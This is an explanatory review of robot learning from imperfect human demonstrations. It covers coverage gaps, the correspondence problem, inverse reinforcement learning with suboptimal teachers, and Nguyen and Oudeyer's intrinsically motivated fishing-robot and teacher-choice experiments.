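# Learning from imperfect human demonstrators: how a teacher's limits shape what a learner explores

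## How a demonstration can steer a learner that also explores

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning that start a learner off with recorded examples of someone else doing a task. A demonstration may contain the teacher's actions, the outcome, or both. Engineers use these methods because learning from scratch can take an impractical amount of trial and error. Many of these learners keep practising after the teacher has gone. The teacher still partly determines what they try and what they never try, and human teachers show only some of the ways a task can be done, in their own style and with some errors.

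In *Learning From Demonstration*, Schaal had a simulated learner swing a pendulum up and balance it at the top. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the learner had to swing it back and forth to build momentum. The learner copied five successful trials by a teacher and then practised on its own. It could swing the pendulum up right away, but learning to balance it took as long as it did for a learner with no teacher. Schaal attributed this to the demonstration covering only a small part of the space of possible states. The learner also had to estimate how good each state was, and it could do that properly only after trying actions throughout that space.

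A *policy* is the rule by which a learner chooses its actions, in this example how hard to push at each angle and speed. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to predict the teacher's action in each situation, which is roughly what the learner did with the five trials. *Exploration* means trying actions or goals whose results the learner does not yet know. *Reinforcement learning* improves a policy by trial and error, guided by a score called the reward. Under *intrinsic motivation*, a learner can do without an outside score and pick what to practise by an internal measure, such as its own recent progress. To aim its next attempt at a particular outcome, such a learner may also build an *inverse model*, a learned map from a desired outcome to an action that produces it.

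### How teachers fall short

Thomaz and Cakmak, in *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots*, asked 14 people to teach a robot called Junior what it could do with five objects. The teachers placed the objects one at a time, Junior poked or grasped them, and from the results it learned to predict whether an object would roll, lift, open and so on. About 29% of the teachers never noticed that a poke could tip some objects over, so their lessons included no examples of tipping. These teachers chose examples rather than performing the actions themselves, but their lessons had the same kind of gap in *coverage*, the part of the possible goals or situations in which the teacher gave demonstrations.

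Most of the teachers also put the objects at a comfortable distance, so they never found out that Junior could grasp things very close to its body. Their examples were all correct but covered only a narrow range of distances, the range at which people naturally place things in front of someone. A learner that trusts these examples also keeps to that range.

The same selectiveness helped with a box whose lid opened only in one orientation and a few positions. People moved the box in very small steps around the positions where it opened and rarely tried others. Junior predicted opening better from their examples than from 756 interactions that the experimenters had gathered by sweeping the workspace systematically. The lid opened so rarely in those interactions that the robot mostly learned to predict failure.

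Teachers also make mistakes, and a learner that only imitates, with no reward to check against, cannot tell the teacher's errors from the teacher's skill. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the result as a performance ceiling at the level of the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can exceed that ceiling because the environment's reward does not depend on what the teacher believed, but without guidance it may need millions of interactions.

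A teacher can also act on information that the learner lacks. When Schaal moved from simulations to a real robot arm balancing a pole, one difficulty was that people balance using internal state that cameras don't record. A learner that fits a rule to the visible positions and movements may then drop the pole, even though the teacher never did.

In 2011, some robotics researchers still assumed that the teacher was omniscient. A pupil who assumes *pedagogical sampling*, meaning that a knowledgeable, helpful teacher picked the examples to convey the whole truth, would conclude that whatever the lesson leaves out is also missing from the world.

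### Copying someone with a different body

The remaining difficulty is that the learner's body may differ from the demonstrator's. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn gave the standard formulation of this problem in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*. The learner has watched a demonstrator go from a starting state through a series of subgoals. It must find and carry out actions with its own body that lead from a corresponding starting state through corresponding subgoals.

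Deciding what counts as "corresponding" is hard. In imitation tests by the dolphin researcher Louis Herman, a trainer's waving forearms matched the dolphin's pectoral fins and the trainer's legs matched its tail. Someone has to choose these pairings, though they look natural. Even two people standing face to face must settle whether a raised left arm calls for a left arm or a right one.

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn also stated the problem formally. A correspondence pairs up the states of the two agents, and pairs up their sequences of actions, so that corresponding actions from corresponding states lead to corresponding states. The learner then tries to keep the total mismatch small:

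$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big((y_i,t_i),(x_i,s_i)\big)$$

The teacher performs the action sequence $t_i$ and arrives in state $y_i$, while the learner performs $s_i$ and arrives in $x_i$. The function $d$ measures how far apart the two states are, and $k$ is the number of points at which they are compared.

The choice of $d$ largely determines what counts as copying the teacher. If $d$ ignores states, only the movements count, which is *mimicry*. If it ignores actions, the learner can reach the teacher's outcome by its own means, which is *emulation*. With $k=1$, only the end result matters. In Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's example, a chess knight copies a queen that zigzags across the board in three moves. The knight cannot make those moves, but it can roughly follow the path or aim for the final square. Whether it has succeeded depends on what the observer chose to measure.

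Sometimes the learner cannot reproduce even one step. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis consider an expert that moves up, down, left and right and a learner that can move only diagonally. Their algorithm detects that the learner cannot take the expert's step and searches further ahead for states that both can reach.

Mimicry and emulation also leave different things open to exploration. Thomaz and Cakmak had robots learn which objects and actions produce a sound, while a partner robot made sounds in 60% of its own interactions. Emulating robots favoured objects like those they had seen make a sound, while mimicking robots copied the partner's actions. When few objects could make a sound, the mimics' performance dropped while the emulators' stayed high. Mimicry worked better when only a few specific actions produced a sound. This may be because a learner no longer has to search the part of the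 problem it copies. It gains most when that part is difficult, and presumably loses most when the teacher gets that part wrong.

### The routes from demonstration to learner

**A goal to practise.** The teacher can show or name an outcome and leave the learner to work out how to reach it. Thomaz and Breazeal's *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration* describes an early system of this kind, built on Leonardo, an expressive robot that played with a programmable toy box. Two internal drives, novelty and mastery, controlled its learning. Novelty rose after an unfamiliar event and prompted the robot to create a new task with that event as its goal. Mastery was the robot's average success rate on the tasks it could start from its current situation, and the robot practised when this was low. When nothing was novel, or mastery was high, it tried something else. For each task, it gave itself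 a reward of 1 when the goal held and 0 otherwise.

A human partner could suggest an action to the robot or point out a state worth remembering ("Look Leo, it's open"). Either made the robot more likely to follow up but did not force it to. The person therefore influenced what the robot explored without giving it movements to copy.

Thomaz and Cakmak report what nine teachers did to this process, compared with the robot learning alone. With a teacher, Leonardo reached the first of the intended goals after 3.56 actions on average, against 11.2 alone. When the experimenters later tested it from five starting states, it could open the lid from 1.56 of them, against 0.58. But it had built fewer tasks overall, 7.55 against 10.4, and none of the nine teachers concentrated on the hardest of the three goals, getting the box to play a song. The guided robot knew less about the box and was better at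 what its teachers cared about. (In Thomaz and Breazeal's single guided session, with a simpler box, the difference had gone the other way, six tasks against four, so the breadth result probably depends on the teacher and the toy.)

**A starting point for action.** This is the pendulum's route: clone the teacher, then improve by reinforcement learning. The learner begins its exploration near the teacher's behaviour, which helps a great deal if that is a good neighbourhood. The teacher's advice need not end when practice begins, either. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis let their learner keep consulting recordings that contain only the expert's states, with no actions. It infers the missing actions from its own experience, by finding which of its moves produced the most similar change. It then looks up what the expert did in a similar situation and compares the two choices:

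$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[Q(s_e,a_e)-Q(s_e,a_a)]\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the learner's current estimate of the total future reward of an action in the expert's state $s_e$, $a_e$ is the expert's inferred action and $a_a$ is the learner's own. The function $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply that number changes with the difference. A high value means the expert still has something to teach. Early in training the estimates of $Q$ are poor, so the algorithm discounts this number according to its confidence in them and the likely error in the inferred action. With this method, the learner earned up to 130% more reward per episode than the same kind of learner without demonstrations. The experts in these experiments were trained programs, whose errors may be less systematic than a person's.

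**Data for a model of the world.** A learner can use a demonstration of someone pushing a pole as a record of what each push does, whether or not the push was wise. It can train a *learned simulator*, or world model, on such records to predict the results of actions, and then practise in the simulator. Schaal's pendulum learner ran five simulated trials after every real one. With a model trained on the demonstrations, it swung the pendulum up well and balanced it stably after two or three real trials. The same model had brought no gain when the learner did not practise in it.

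On the robot arm, learning from scratch took 10 to 20 trials. After a 30-second demonstration, the arm succeeded in one trial, with a variety of poles and regardless of who in the laboratory gave the demonstration. The teacher's style matters less with this approach because the pole follows the same physics whoever moves it, and even mistakes provide accurate data about how poles fall. Poor coverage still causes problems because the simulator has to extrapolate to actions the teacher never took.

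**Evidence about the reward.** Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and the learner then pursues that reward in its own way. Atkeson and Schaal (1997) did this for a pendulum on a real robot arm, after finding that mimicking the demonstrated motion was not enough to swing it up. The inference depends on how well the demonstrator pursues the reward, which can't be determined from behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into a policy and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$. Any reward is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward is. This is true even if the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly,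 so more observation doesn't help. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because every sensible pair $(p, R)$ has a counterpart $(-p, -R)$ that takes hardly any longer to describe. The counterpart is a person who wants exactly the opposite and is systematically terrible at getting it. The learner therefore needs some assumption about the planner or the reward that comes from outside the data.

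One such assumption is a declared limit on how bad the teacher is. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe each demonstrator by a vector $d$, which records how often the demonstrator takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Under a candidate reward $r$ the demonstrator earns $r^\top d$, and falls short of the best possible behaviour by

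$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(r,d)=\max_{\tilde d}\; r^\top \tilde d - r^\top d .$$

If we assume that the teacher is at most $\epsilon$ short of optimal, we can rule out every reward under which the shortfall would be larger. With several teachers, a reward must satisfy every teacher's bound. A tight enough bound rules out the reversed reward described by Armstrong and Mindermann, because the teacher would fall too far short of optimal under it. It does not rule out a flat reward, under which all behaviour is equally good, so Kim and colleagues choose the remaining reward that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor baseline.

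The bound makes it possible to combine teachers even when none of them is good. Poiani and colleagues had already shown, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), that extra imperfect demonstrators narrow the set of possible rewards, but their result still required one demonstrator to be optimal. Kim and colleagues prove that sufficient coverage can replace the optimal teacher. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut, and measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the inferred reward, with zero being ideal. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. A standard method that pools the data and treats every teacher as noisily rational barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550.

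All of this requires an accurate bound, since one that is too tight can exclude the true reward and one that is too loose excludes very little. When nobody knows the right value, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a mild bound and lowering it while watching how the learner performs, which is a tuning heuristic with no guarantee. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead assumes that the demonstrator is only slightly mistaken about the objective and acts on a reward close to the true one. A learner that uses the inferred reward in a new setting then performs about as well as the demonstrator would have there, so the demonstrator's mistake carries over.

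## A simulated fishing robot taught over only half of the water

Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer (2011), in *Constraining the Size Growth of the Task Space*, were among those who assumed an omniscient teacher. Their formal description of the lesson gives the teacher a perfect model of the world. They simulated a robot arm holding a fishing rod, which had to learn to drop the hook at any point within its reach on the water. The arm mostly practised on its own, driven by intrinsic motivation, and received a demonstration every 150 movements. The teacher generated movements by the same rules as the robot, so the robot could reproduce every demonstration and had no correspondence problem to solve.

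The omniscient teacher was a set of 27 recorded movements. The researchers had let earlier robots explore, either at random or by intrinsic motivation, and pooled about 70,000 points where the hook landed. They divided that area into small squares and picked movements that reliably landed the hook in a given square. The teacher could therefore demonstrate only what earlier robots had found. Even so, it helped the learner explore a patch of water around (−0.5, −0.25), on axes running from −1 to 1, that very few movements reach. A robot moving at random and one exploring by intrinsic motivation without a teacher had both ignored this patch.

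Nguyen and colleagues wrote that a study with a non-omniscient teacher should show how the demonstrations bias what the robot explores. In a companion paper, *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstration* (2011), they called for experiments with human demonstrations that would address biased teachers and mismatched movements. Nguyen and Oudeyer ran such an experiment in *Properties for Efficient Demonstrations to a Socially Guided Intrinsically Motivated Learner* (2012). They recorded a person's demonstrations over the whole of the water, then in some runs gave the robot only those from one half. The result depended heavily on which half they used, probably because of how the robot picks its goals.

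### How the unaided robot picks its goals

The robot's learning algorithm is an older one, SAGG-RIAC, with demonstrations added. The name stands for Self-Adaptive Goal Generation and Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, and Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, give the full account of it. SAGG-RIAC chooses a goal first and then looks for a movement that achieves it. For the fishing robot a goal is a point on the water, which takes two numbers to describe, while a movement takes 25. Many different movements drop the hook in the same place, so a robot that experiments with movements directly spends most of its time getting the same few results. (Researchers later built goal-setting of this kind into reinforcement learning and into "autotelic" agents, which set their own goals, according to *Intrinsically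 Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017).)

After each attempt, the robot gives itself a competence score:

$$\gamma=-\frac{D(\text{goal},\ \text{landing point})}{D(\text{starting point},\ \text{goal})}$$

Here $D$ is distance, and any score below −1 counts as −1. A score of 0 means the hook landed on the goal, and −1 means it ended up no closer than it started. The division makes near and far goals comparable, so a 10-metre miss on a goal 100 metres away scores the same as a 100-metre miss on a goal one kilometre away.

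The robot divides the space of goals into regions and keeps a list of its scores in each. It then asks where its scores are changing. For each region it takes the last $\zeta$ goals it attempted there and compares the older half of them with the newer half:

$$\text{interest}=\frac{1}{\zeta}\,\left|\ \sum_{\text{older half}}\gamma_j\;-\sum_{\text{newer half}}\gamma_j\ \right|$$

Baranes and Oudeyer call this quantity *competence progress*. Suppose $\zeta$ is 8 and the robot is improving in some region, with scores of −0.8, −0.7, −0.7, −0.6, −0.4, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.2. The older four add up to −2.8 and the newer four to −1.2, so the interest is 1.6/8, or 0.2. In a region where the robot has never brought the hook closer to a goal than its starting point, all eight scores are −1, both halves add up to −4, and the interest is 0.

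A region where every attempt succeeds also has an interest of 0. This is deliberate, since a robot should not spend time on what it has mastered or what it can never do. In one of Baranes and Oudeyer's experiments, the arm could reach less than a ninth of the space from which it drew its goals, so a robot that kept trying impossible goals would have wasted most of its practice. But the robot cannot tell a difficult goal from an impossible one until it makes some progress on it.

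The formula uses the absolute value so that falling scores count as well. If part of the robot breaks, the robot will return to places it used to reach and test whether it still can. Noise presumably adds to interest too. Scores in a familiar region vary a little from one attempt to the next, whereas in a run of complete failures the score stays at −1.

At the start there is only one region. Once the robot has attempted a set number of goals in it (50 in one experiment, 30 in another), the algorithm tries a number of random straight cuts and keeps the one with the highest value of

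$$n_1\, n_2\,\left|\text{interest}_1-\text{interest}_2\right|$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of attempted goals on the two sides. The cut separates places where the robot is progressing from places where it isn't, and the product $n_1 n_2$ penalises cuts that shave off a sliver with hardly any goals in it. The same thing then happens inside each new region.

To set its next goal, the robot uses one of three methods, chosen at random. Typically, 70% of the time, it picks region $n$ with probability

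$$P_n=\frac{\text{interest}_n-\min_i(\text{interest}_i)}{\sum_i\big(\text{interest}_i-\min_k(\text{interest}_k)\big)}$$

and draws a random goal inside it. Another 20% of the time it draws a goal from anywhere in the whole space. In the remaining 10% it picks a region by the formula above and sets a goal close to the one where it has done worst.

Because of the subtraction, the least interesting region always has a probability of zero. If three regions have interests of 0.20, 0.06 and 0.01, the numerators are 0.19, 0.05 and 0, and the probabilities are about 79%, 21% and 0%. The formula excludes the third region even though the robot was making slight progress there. Practising near its worst goal doesn't help, since that method chooses the region by the same formula. Only goals drawn from the whole space can fall in the neglected region, and if it covers a tenth of the space, it will receive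 about two goals in every hundred.

Those few goals may not help much. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2013), in *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills*, describe how the fishing robot tries to reach a goal. It first finds the hook's past landing point closest to the goal. The further that point is from the goal, the more likely the robot is to make a completely random movement. Otherwise it searches locally. It picks one of the remembered movements that landed the hook near the goal, preferring a close landing and consistent results from similar movements. It then averages the movements most similar to that one, giving most weight to those that landed the hook nearest the goal. It tries the resulting movement and refines it with the Nelder–Mead method, which maintains a set of candidate movements (26 here) and keeps replacing candidates until the hook lands close enough.

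The rod starts close to the surface, so most random movements drop the hook around one spot. The arm has to lift the rod in quite specific ways to get the hook elsewhere. When an occasional goal falls in a difficult area, the robot therefore often tries random movements that land the hook in the easy area. The score for the difficult area stays poor and flat, so the interest value for that area stays near zero.

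An unaided robot can escape this by luck or by working outwards from what it already reaches, and SAGG-RIAC covered the water far more evenly than random movement. In Baranes and Oudeyer's fishing simulation, the arm had four joints and each movement took four numbers. After 10,000 casts without a teacher, the robot's landing points closely matched the whole reachable area. In the later simulations, where each movement took 24 or 25 numbers, a teacher could still show the robot somewhere new.

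### What a demonstration changes

The version with a teacher is SGIM-D, or Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation by Demonstration. In the experiments with a human teacher, it received a demonstration every 30 movements. Each one was a recording of how the six joints moved and where the hook hit the water.

The robot first has to translate the recording into its own movement code, which consists of 25 numbers. Of these, 24 are target positions, four for each of the six joints, spread evenly over the movement. Each joint follows a smooth curve between its targets. The remaining number sets the duration of the whole movement. A person's movement may not have this form, so the robot looks for the target positions whose curves come closest to the recorded ones.

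The robot then performs the translated movement five times, with a small random change each time, and records where the hook lands. This part is mimicry, at least until the robot starts using the results. The robot also emulates the teacher by treating the demonstrated landing point as a goal, scoring how well it can reach that point, and entering the score on its map of interest. It then goes back to setting its own goals for 25 movements.

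Over 5,000 movements, this adds up to about 167 demonstrations and 830 imitations. The robot chooses the other five-sixths of its movements itself, but the teacher still affects them. After a demonstration in a difficult area, the robot can start a local search from the movement it remembers. As its scores nearby begin to improve, the region becomes interesting, and the robot returns there without prompting.

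A person recorded the demonstrations by moving a real robot arm by hand while a simulated arm with a rod copied it on the screen. The person aimed at a grid of points on the water and, after some practice, produced 127 demonstrations spread evenly over the reachable area. The simulated line had 30 jointed segments, so its swing was hard to predict. When Nguyen and Oudeyer repeated one movement 20 times, the landing points varied with a standard deviation of about 0.07 along one axis, on water about 2 units across.

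After every 1,000 movements, each robot tried to hit 358 points scattered over the reachable water, and its score was the average distance by which it missed. During practice, the teaching program tracked which areas the robot had explored least and took each demonstration from one of them, picked at random. Few human teachers would be this attentive, so the program's demonstrations were probably better timed than a person's would be.

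With the full set of human demonstrations, SGIM-D had about half the error of a robot moving at random, close to the minimum that the simulation's noise allowed. SAGG-RIAC, which had no teacher, did worse than SGIM-D but still clearly beat random movement. A robot that spent all its time repeating the latest demonstration with small variations did about as well as SAGG-RIAC. A robot that only watched the demonstrations and never moved did worst, with more error than even random movement.

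### Teaching the easy half or the hard half

For the experiment on coverage, Nguyen and Oudeyer split the 127 human demonstrations by where the hook had landed. One subset covered the half of the water that random movements and SAGG-RIAC already reached often, and the other covered the difficult half. The same person produced both subsets, and the robot received demonstrations equally often whichever subset it learned from.

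The robot with demonstrations only in the hard half of the water performed about as well as the robot with demonstrations everywhere. The robot with demonstrations only in the easy half had a lower error than random movement but a higher error than SAGG-RIAC, which learns without a teacher.

Records of where the hook landed during practice fit this. Random movements landed it mostly around the easy spot, and SAGG-RIAC spread it much more widely. Demonstrations over the whole water, or over the hard half, widened the explored area further and made coverage more even. With the easy-half teacher, the robot explored more widely than it did with random movements but less widely than with SAGG-RIAC. It explored around the demonstrated area and neglected the rest.

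The two teachers that each demonstrated in only one half covered about the same amount of water, so the amount covered was a poor predictor of the result. Leaving out the easy half made almost no difference, because the robot found its way around there anyway. Demonstrations in the hard half showed the robot something it was unlikely to find alone. Thomaz and Cakmak's teachers helped in much the same way with the box that rarely opened.

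It is harder to explain why demonstrations in the easy half would do harm than why they would help less, but there are at least two possible reasons. One is lost time. The robot spends five of every 30 movements imitating things it could have learned anyway, which leaves it a sixth less practice of its own. That alone doesn't explain why it explored a smaller area than SAGG-RIAC, unless the lost practice happened to matter more than the rest.

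Nguyen and Oudeyer's explanation is that the teacher draws the robot's attention to the easy tasks, which could happen through the selection rule. Each new demonstration gives the robot a slightly different movement to build on in the easy half, so its scores there keep changing and its interest stays above zero. Scores in the hard half barely change, so interest is lowest there and the subtraction reduces the probability of choosing that half to zero. The robot then visits it only through random goals, most of which end in a random movement back to the easy side. An unaided robot would eventually exhaust the easy half and lose interest in it, but regular demonstrations may delay this for as long as they continue.

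This is a plausible reading of the algorithm, but the experiment does not isolate this effect. A further experiment could stop the easy-half demonstrations after 1,000 movements. If they were only holding the robot's attention on that half, the robot should start to catch up with SAGG-RIAC. Another experiment could make SAGG-RIAC repeat its own easy movements for five turns in every 30, to measure how much the lost time slows learning.

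Demonstrations in the hard half also contain the movements that lift the rod and throw the hook further, and these may be more useful for learning to reach other places, including the easy ones. The hard-half teacher may therefore have succeeded partly because of how the arm moved, as well as where the hook landed. The evidence consists of error curves and, for the explored areas, two example runs per condition. There is no statistical test comparing the two halves, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction, which is clear.

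Nguyen and Oudeyer conclude that their findings hold for any algorithm that learns many tasks by interacting with a teacher, which goes well beyond their evidence from one simulated arm. The harm from the easy-half teacher seems to depend on the learner choosing goals where it has recently improved and ignoring areas where it has not. A robot that chose all its goals evenly across the water would set half of them in the hard half whatever the teacher did, though it might waste more effort in other ways.

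### Human movements that were hard to copy and still helped

The half-coverage experiment varied where the demonstrations landed. Nguyen and Oudeyer also varied who gave the demonstrations, using three sets that covered the same area. They compared the human set with two sets taken from the memories of robots that had already trained with SAGG-RIAC. For one, they picked movements at random but kept them evenly spread over the water. For the other, they picked movements that landed in nearly the same place each time the robot repeated them.

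The robot demonstrations had an advantage because they were already in the learner's own movement code. The human movements had to be translated, and for some joints the best available curve was still far from the recorded one. As a result, the robot that only watched did better with either set of robot demonstrations than with the human set. This robot stores each translated movement together with the place where the *teacher's* hook landed. If the translation is poor, the movement sends the hook somewhere else, and the robot cannot detect the error.

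With SGIM-D the order changed, and the human demonstrations led to lower error than the randomly chosen robot demonstrations. The difference was statistically significant. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2013) add that the human set also did slightly better than the reliable robot set.

SGIM-D carries out the translated movement itself and records where its own hook lands, so even a bad translation gives it a correct fact about a slightly different movement. Practice therefore corrects for a mismatch that would harm a learner that only watched. This explains why the human demonstrations were no worse than the others, but not why they were better.

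Nguyen and Oudeyer attribute this to the regular way people move. When they plotted the demonstrations for one joint, the robots' movements looked disorganised, while the person's all had the same shape, rising or falling steadily, and differed mainly in where they ended. An analysis of variance comparing the human movements with random ones gave a p-value of about $4\times10^{-40}$, so a difference this large would almost never arise by chance if the human movements were random too. They also found in a second analysis that robots with different teachers went on to try different kinds of movement. On this account, the person's habit confined the robot to a small, orderly set of movements, where it could generalise more easily.

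The robot's local search makes this quite plausible. To reach a new goal, the robot picks one stored movement that landed nearby and averages the movements most similar to it. This should work best when it has stored many close variants that landed in slightly different places. When demonstrations share the same shape, practicing around one probably adds useful variants of another. Unrelated demonstrations would leave the robot with only a few variants of each.

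Baranes and Oudeyer report a related problem in their simpler fishing simulation, which had no teacher. After about 6,000 casts, their robot's error rose slightly. They attribute the rise to the robot discovering new ways to reach places it had already mastered. The old and new movements interfered with each other until the robot had practised the new ones enough to keep them apart. A teacher who always moves in the same way would reduce this interference.

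Still, the data on the human teacher do not establish that regularity was the cause. The tiny p-value is strong evidence that the person's movements were not random, as anyone would expect, but it is not evidence that their regularity lowered the error. The second analysis shows that the teacher influenced which movements the robot tried, but not that this influence was why the robot learned better.

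The reliable robot demonstrations were as disorganised as the randomly chosen ones but produced significantly lower error, so reliability helps on its own. The human movements were smooth and steady, so they may well have been reliable too, and that could account for most of their advantage. Regularity would then explain at most the gap between the human set and the reliable robot set, which Nguyen and Oudeyer describe as slight and for which they report no test.

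A cleaner experiment would compare two sets of robot demonstrations that are equally reliable and land in the same places, one made up of similar movements and the other of dissimilar ones. It wouldn't need a person. Until someone runs it, the regularity account is a good hypothesis with some support from how the algorithm averages.

With all three teachers, SGIM-D beat SAGG-RIAC and the robot that only imitated. (The 2012 paper gives the significance test for movement 6,000, although its protocol ended the runs at 5,000.) Nguyen and Oudeyer describe the algorithm as robust to the quality of the demonstrations. This is fair for the quality of the movements, since the robot could make good use of movements it could not reproduce. But the algorithm was much less robust to a poor choice of goals, as the easy-half teacher had shown.

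### A much larger space of goals

In the experiments so far, the researchers had limited the space of possible goals to little more than the water the hook could reach. This considerably helps a robot without a teacher, because most of the goals it sets are then within reach. In the 2013 article, Nguyen and Oudeyer removed this help by making each side of the space 100 times longer, so that it was 10,000 times larger than the reachable area.

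SAGG-RIAC's error increased but stayed below that of random movement. SGIM-D, with demonstrations over the whole water, still reached the test points with good precision. SAGG-RIAC scattered the goals it set for itself over the entire space, while SGIM-D concentrated its goals around the part it could reach.

A goal drawn evenly from the enlarged space has a one in 10,000 chance of being reachable. By a rough calculation, even if the unaided robot had set a new goal for each of its 5,000 movements, it would have had only about a 39% chance of picking at least one reachable goal. The robot needs several attempts in a region where its scores change before it can use the interest formula to choose where to explore. A demonstration lets it skip the search for such a region, because it provides a goal that somebody can certainly reach.

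Nguyen and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2011 in a space 20 times larger, where the teacher's contribution also grew with the size of the space. Their teacher was the artificial one that used the robot's own movement code. In the later test, a person gave the demonstrations, so the benefit persisted despite the imperfect translation.

This complicates the conclusion that an easy-half teacher is worse than none. In the small space, the unaided robot was already searching roughly where the water was, so the easy-half demonstrations mostly covered things it would have discovered anyway. In the enlarged space, the same demonstrations would show it which tiny part of the space is worth exploring, so an easy-half teacher might be much better than none, even though half the water would still be neglected. Neither paper reports results for an easy-half teacher in the enlarged space. Whether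 a gap in the teaching does harm probably depends on how well the learner could have managed alone, which in turn depends on how much the engineers have already narrowed the search by setting its boundaries.

### One teacher

All the learning took place in simulation, although the demonstrator handled a real arm. A more serious limitation is that there was only one demonstrator. Nguyen and Oudeyer refer to an "expert teacher" in both the 2012 paper and the 2013 article, but in the article they add that the teacher was one of the authors, had no experience of fishing, and had made only a few practice attempts before the recording.

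The two descriptions are compatible if the expertise was in robots. An author knows how the learner works and what kind of demonstration it can use, and may unintentionally move the arm to suit it. The task also called for even coverage, since the person was aiming at a grid. Someone with no interest in the algorithm might have moved the arm less regularly or left out parts of the water.

Relying on one teacher matters less for the half-coverage result than for the result on human movements. The researchers created the gap in coverage themselves by withholding demonstrations, so comparing the two halves would be informative whoever had made the recordings, though it doesn't tell us how often real teachers would stay in the easy half. The result on human movements rests on one person's habits and may not hold for another teacher. Nguyen and Oudeyer make a related point about the robot that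 only imitated. Its results varied little from run to run, but every run used the same teacher, and they expected more variation with several.

They planned to repeat the work with a real fishing rod and non-expert teachers. They also suggested that the robot should be able to decide when and whom to imitate, an idea Nguyen (2013) later developed in *A Curious Robot Learner for Interactive Goal-Babbling*.

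## A robot that chooses among teachers and misreads one of them

The fishing robot received a demonstration every 30 movements, whether or not it needed one, and always from the same teacher. In *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals*, Nguyen and Oudeyer (2012) left these choices to the robot. Their algorithm, SGIM-ACTS (Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation with Active Choice of Teacher and Strategy), lets a robot decide whether to practise alone or ask for help, which teacher to ask, and whether to copy the teacher's movement or only the outcome. They tested it with three teachers and made the robot misread the movements of one.

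### A separate record for each way of learning

SGIM-ACTS works in episodes, short runs of attempts with one goal and one strategy. When the robot practises alone, it follows SAGG-RIAC. When it mimics, it sets its own goal, and the teacher gives the demonstration whose outcome is closest to that goal. The robot then repeats the movement with small variations. When it emulates, the teacher gives a random demonstration (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2013, *Strategic Robot Learner for Interactive Goal-Babbling*). The robot adopts the demonstrated outcome as its goal and ignores the movement. With three teachers, each of whom it can mimic or emulate, and the option of practising alone, the robot has seven strategies.

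After each episode the robot works out its progress, meaning how much better it can now reach the goal than when the episode began, per movement tried. It files this number under the region of goals it was practising and the strategy it was using. The interest of a strategy $\sigma$ in a region $R$ is then

$$\text{interest}_R(\sigma)=\frac{\text{mean of the last }\delta\text{ progress values for }\sigma\text{ in }R}{\kappa(\sigma)}$$

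where $\kappa(\sigma)$ is the cost of the strategy. In the experiment, every strategy that involved a teacher cost 2 and practising alone cost 1, so a teacher had to bring more than twice as much progress to be the more interesting option.

Suppose that a robot is learning to place a ball at different angles, that it has two teachers, A and B, and that it misreads B's movements. After a while its records might look like this:

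| Strategy | Recent progress | Cost | Interest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practise alone | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 18% |
| Mimic A | 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 32% |
| Emulate A | 0.16 | 2 | 0.08 | 25% |
| Mimic B | 0.02 | 2 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Emulate B | 0.16 | 2 | 0.08 | 25% |

The robot calculates the probabilities by the same rule as the fishing robot, subtracting the lowest interest from each value and then dividing by the total. When there are several regions, the robot draws once from all pairs of region and strategy to choose what to practise, how, and with whom.

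The robot keeps two records for B in this example. If it kept only one score per teacher, B's average progress would be 0.09 and the interest 0.045, which is less than for practising alone. B would then rank last and have zero probability of being chosen, even though B's outcomes are as useful as A's.

The robot uses this draw in 70% of episodes. In another 25%, it draws the same way but sets the goal near the one it has done worst at. In the remaining 5%, it picks both goal and strategy at random.

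### Throwing and placing a ball

The robot was a simulated arm with one joint. Each movement consisted of seven accelerations and seven durations (14 numbers), and the arm released a ball at the end. For a throw, the outcome was how far and how high the ball went, and the ball could bounce off a wall at distance 10. To place the ball, the arm had to be almost still (a speed below 0.01), and the outcome was the angle at which the arm stopped. Placing was harder because the robot controlled accelerations, which had to cancel out almost exactly.

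The teachers were also simulated, and each had a set of demonstrations spread evenly over the outcomes it could produce. One could only throw, and the other two were experts in placing. The robot read one placing expert's demonstrations correctly, but it reversed the signs of the sixth and seventh accelerations in the other's and did not try to correct this.

A short calculation suggests how much damage the misreading does. If the arm starts at rest, its final speed is the sum of each acceleration $a_i$ times its duration $t_i$, and in a correct placement that sum is zero. Reversing the last two accelerations gives

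$$v'=\sum_{i=1}^{5}a_it_i-a_6t_6-a_7t_7=-2\,(a_6t_6+a_7t_7)$$

The robot speeds up during the last two phases of the movement, when it should be braking the arm. It releases the ball at twice the speed it had when braking should have started, so the ball flies off, and small variations on the movement won't fix that.

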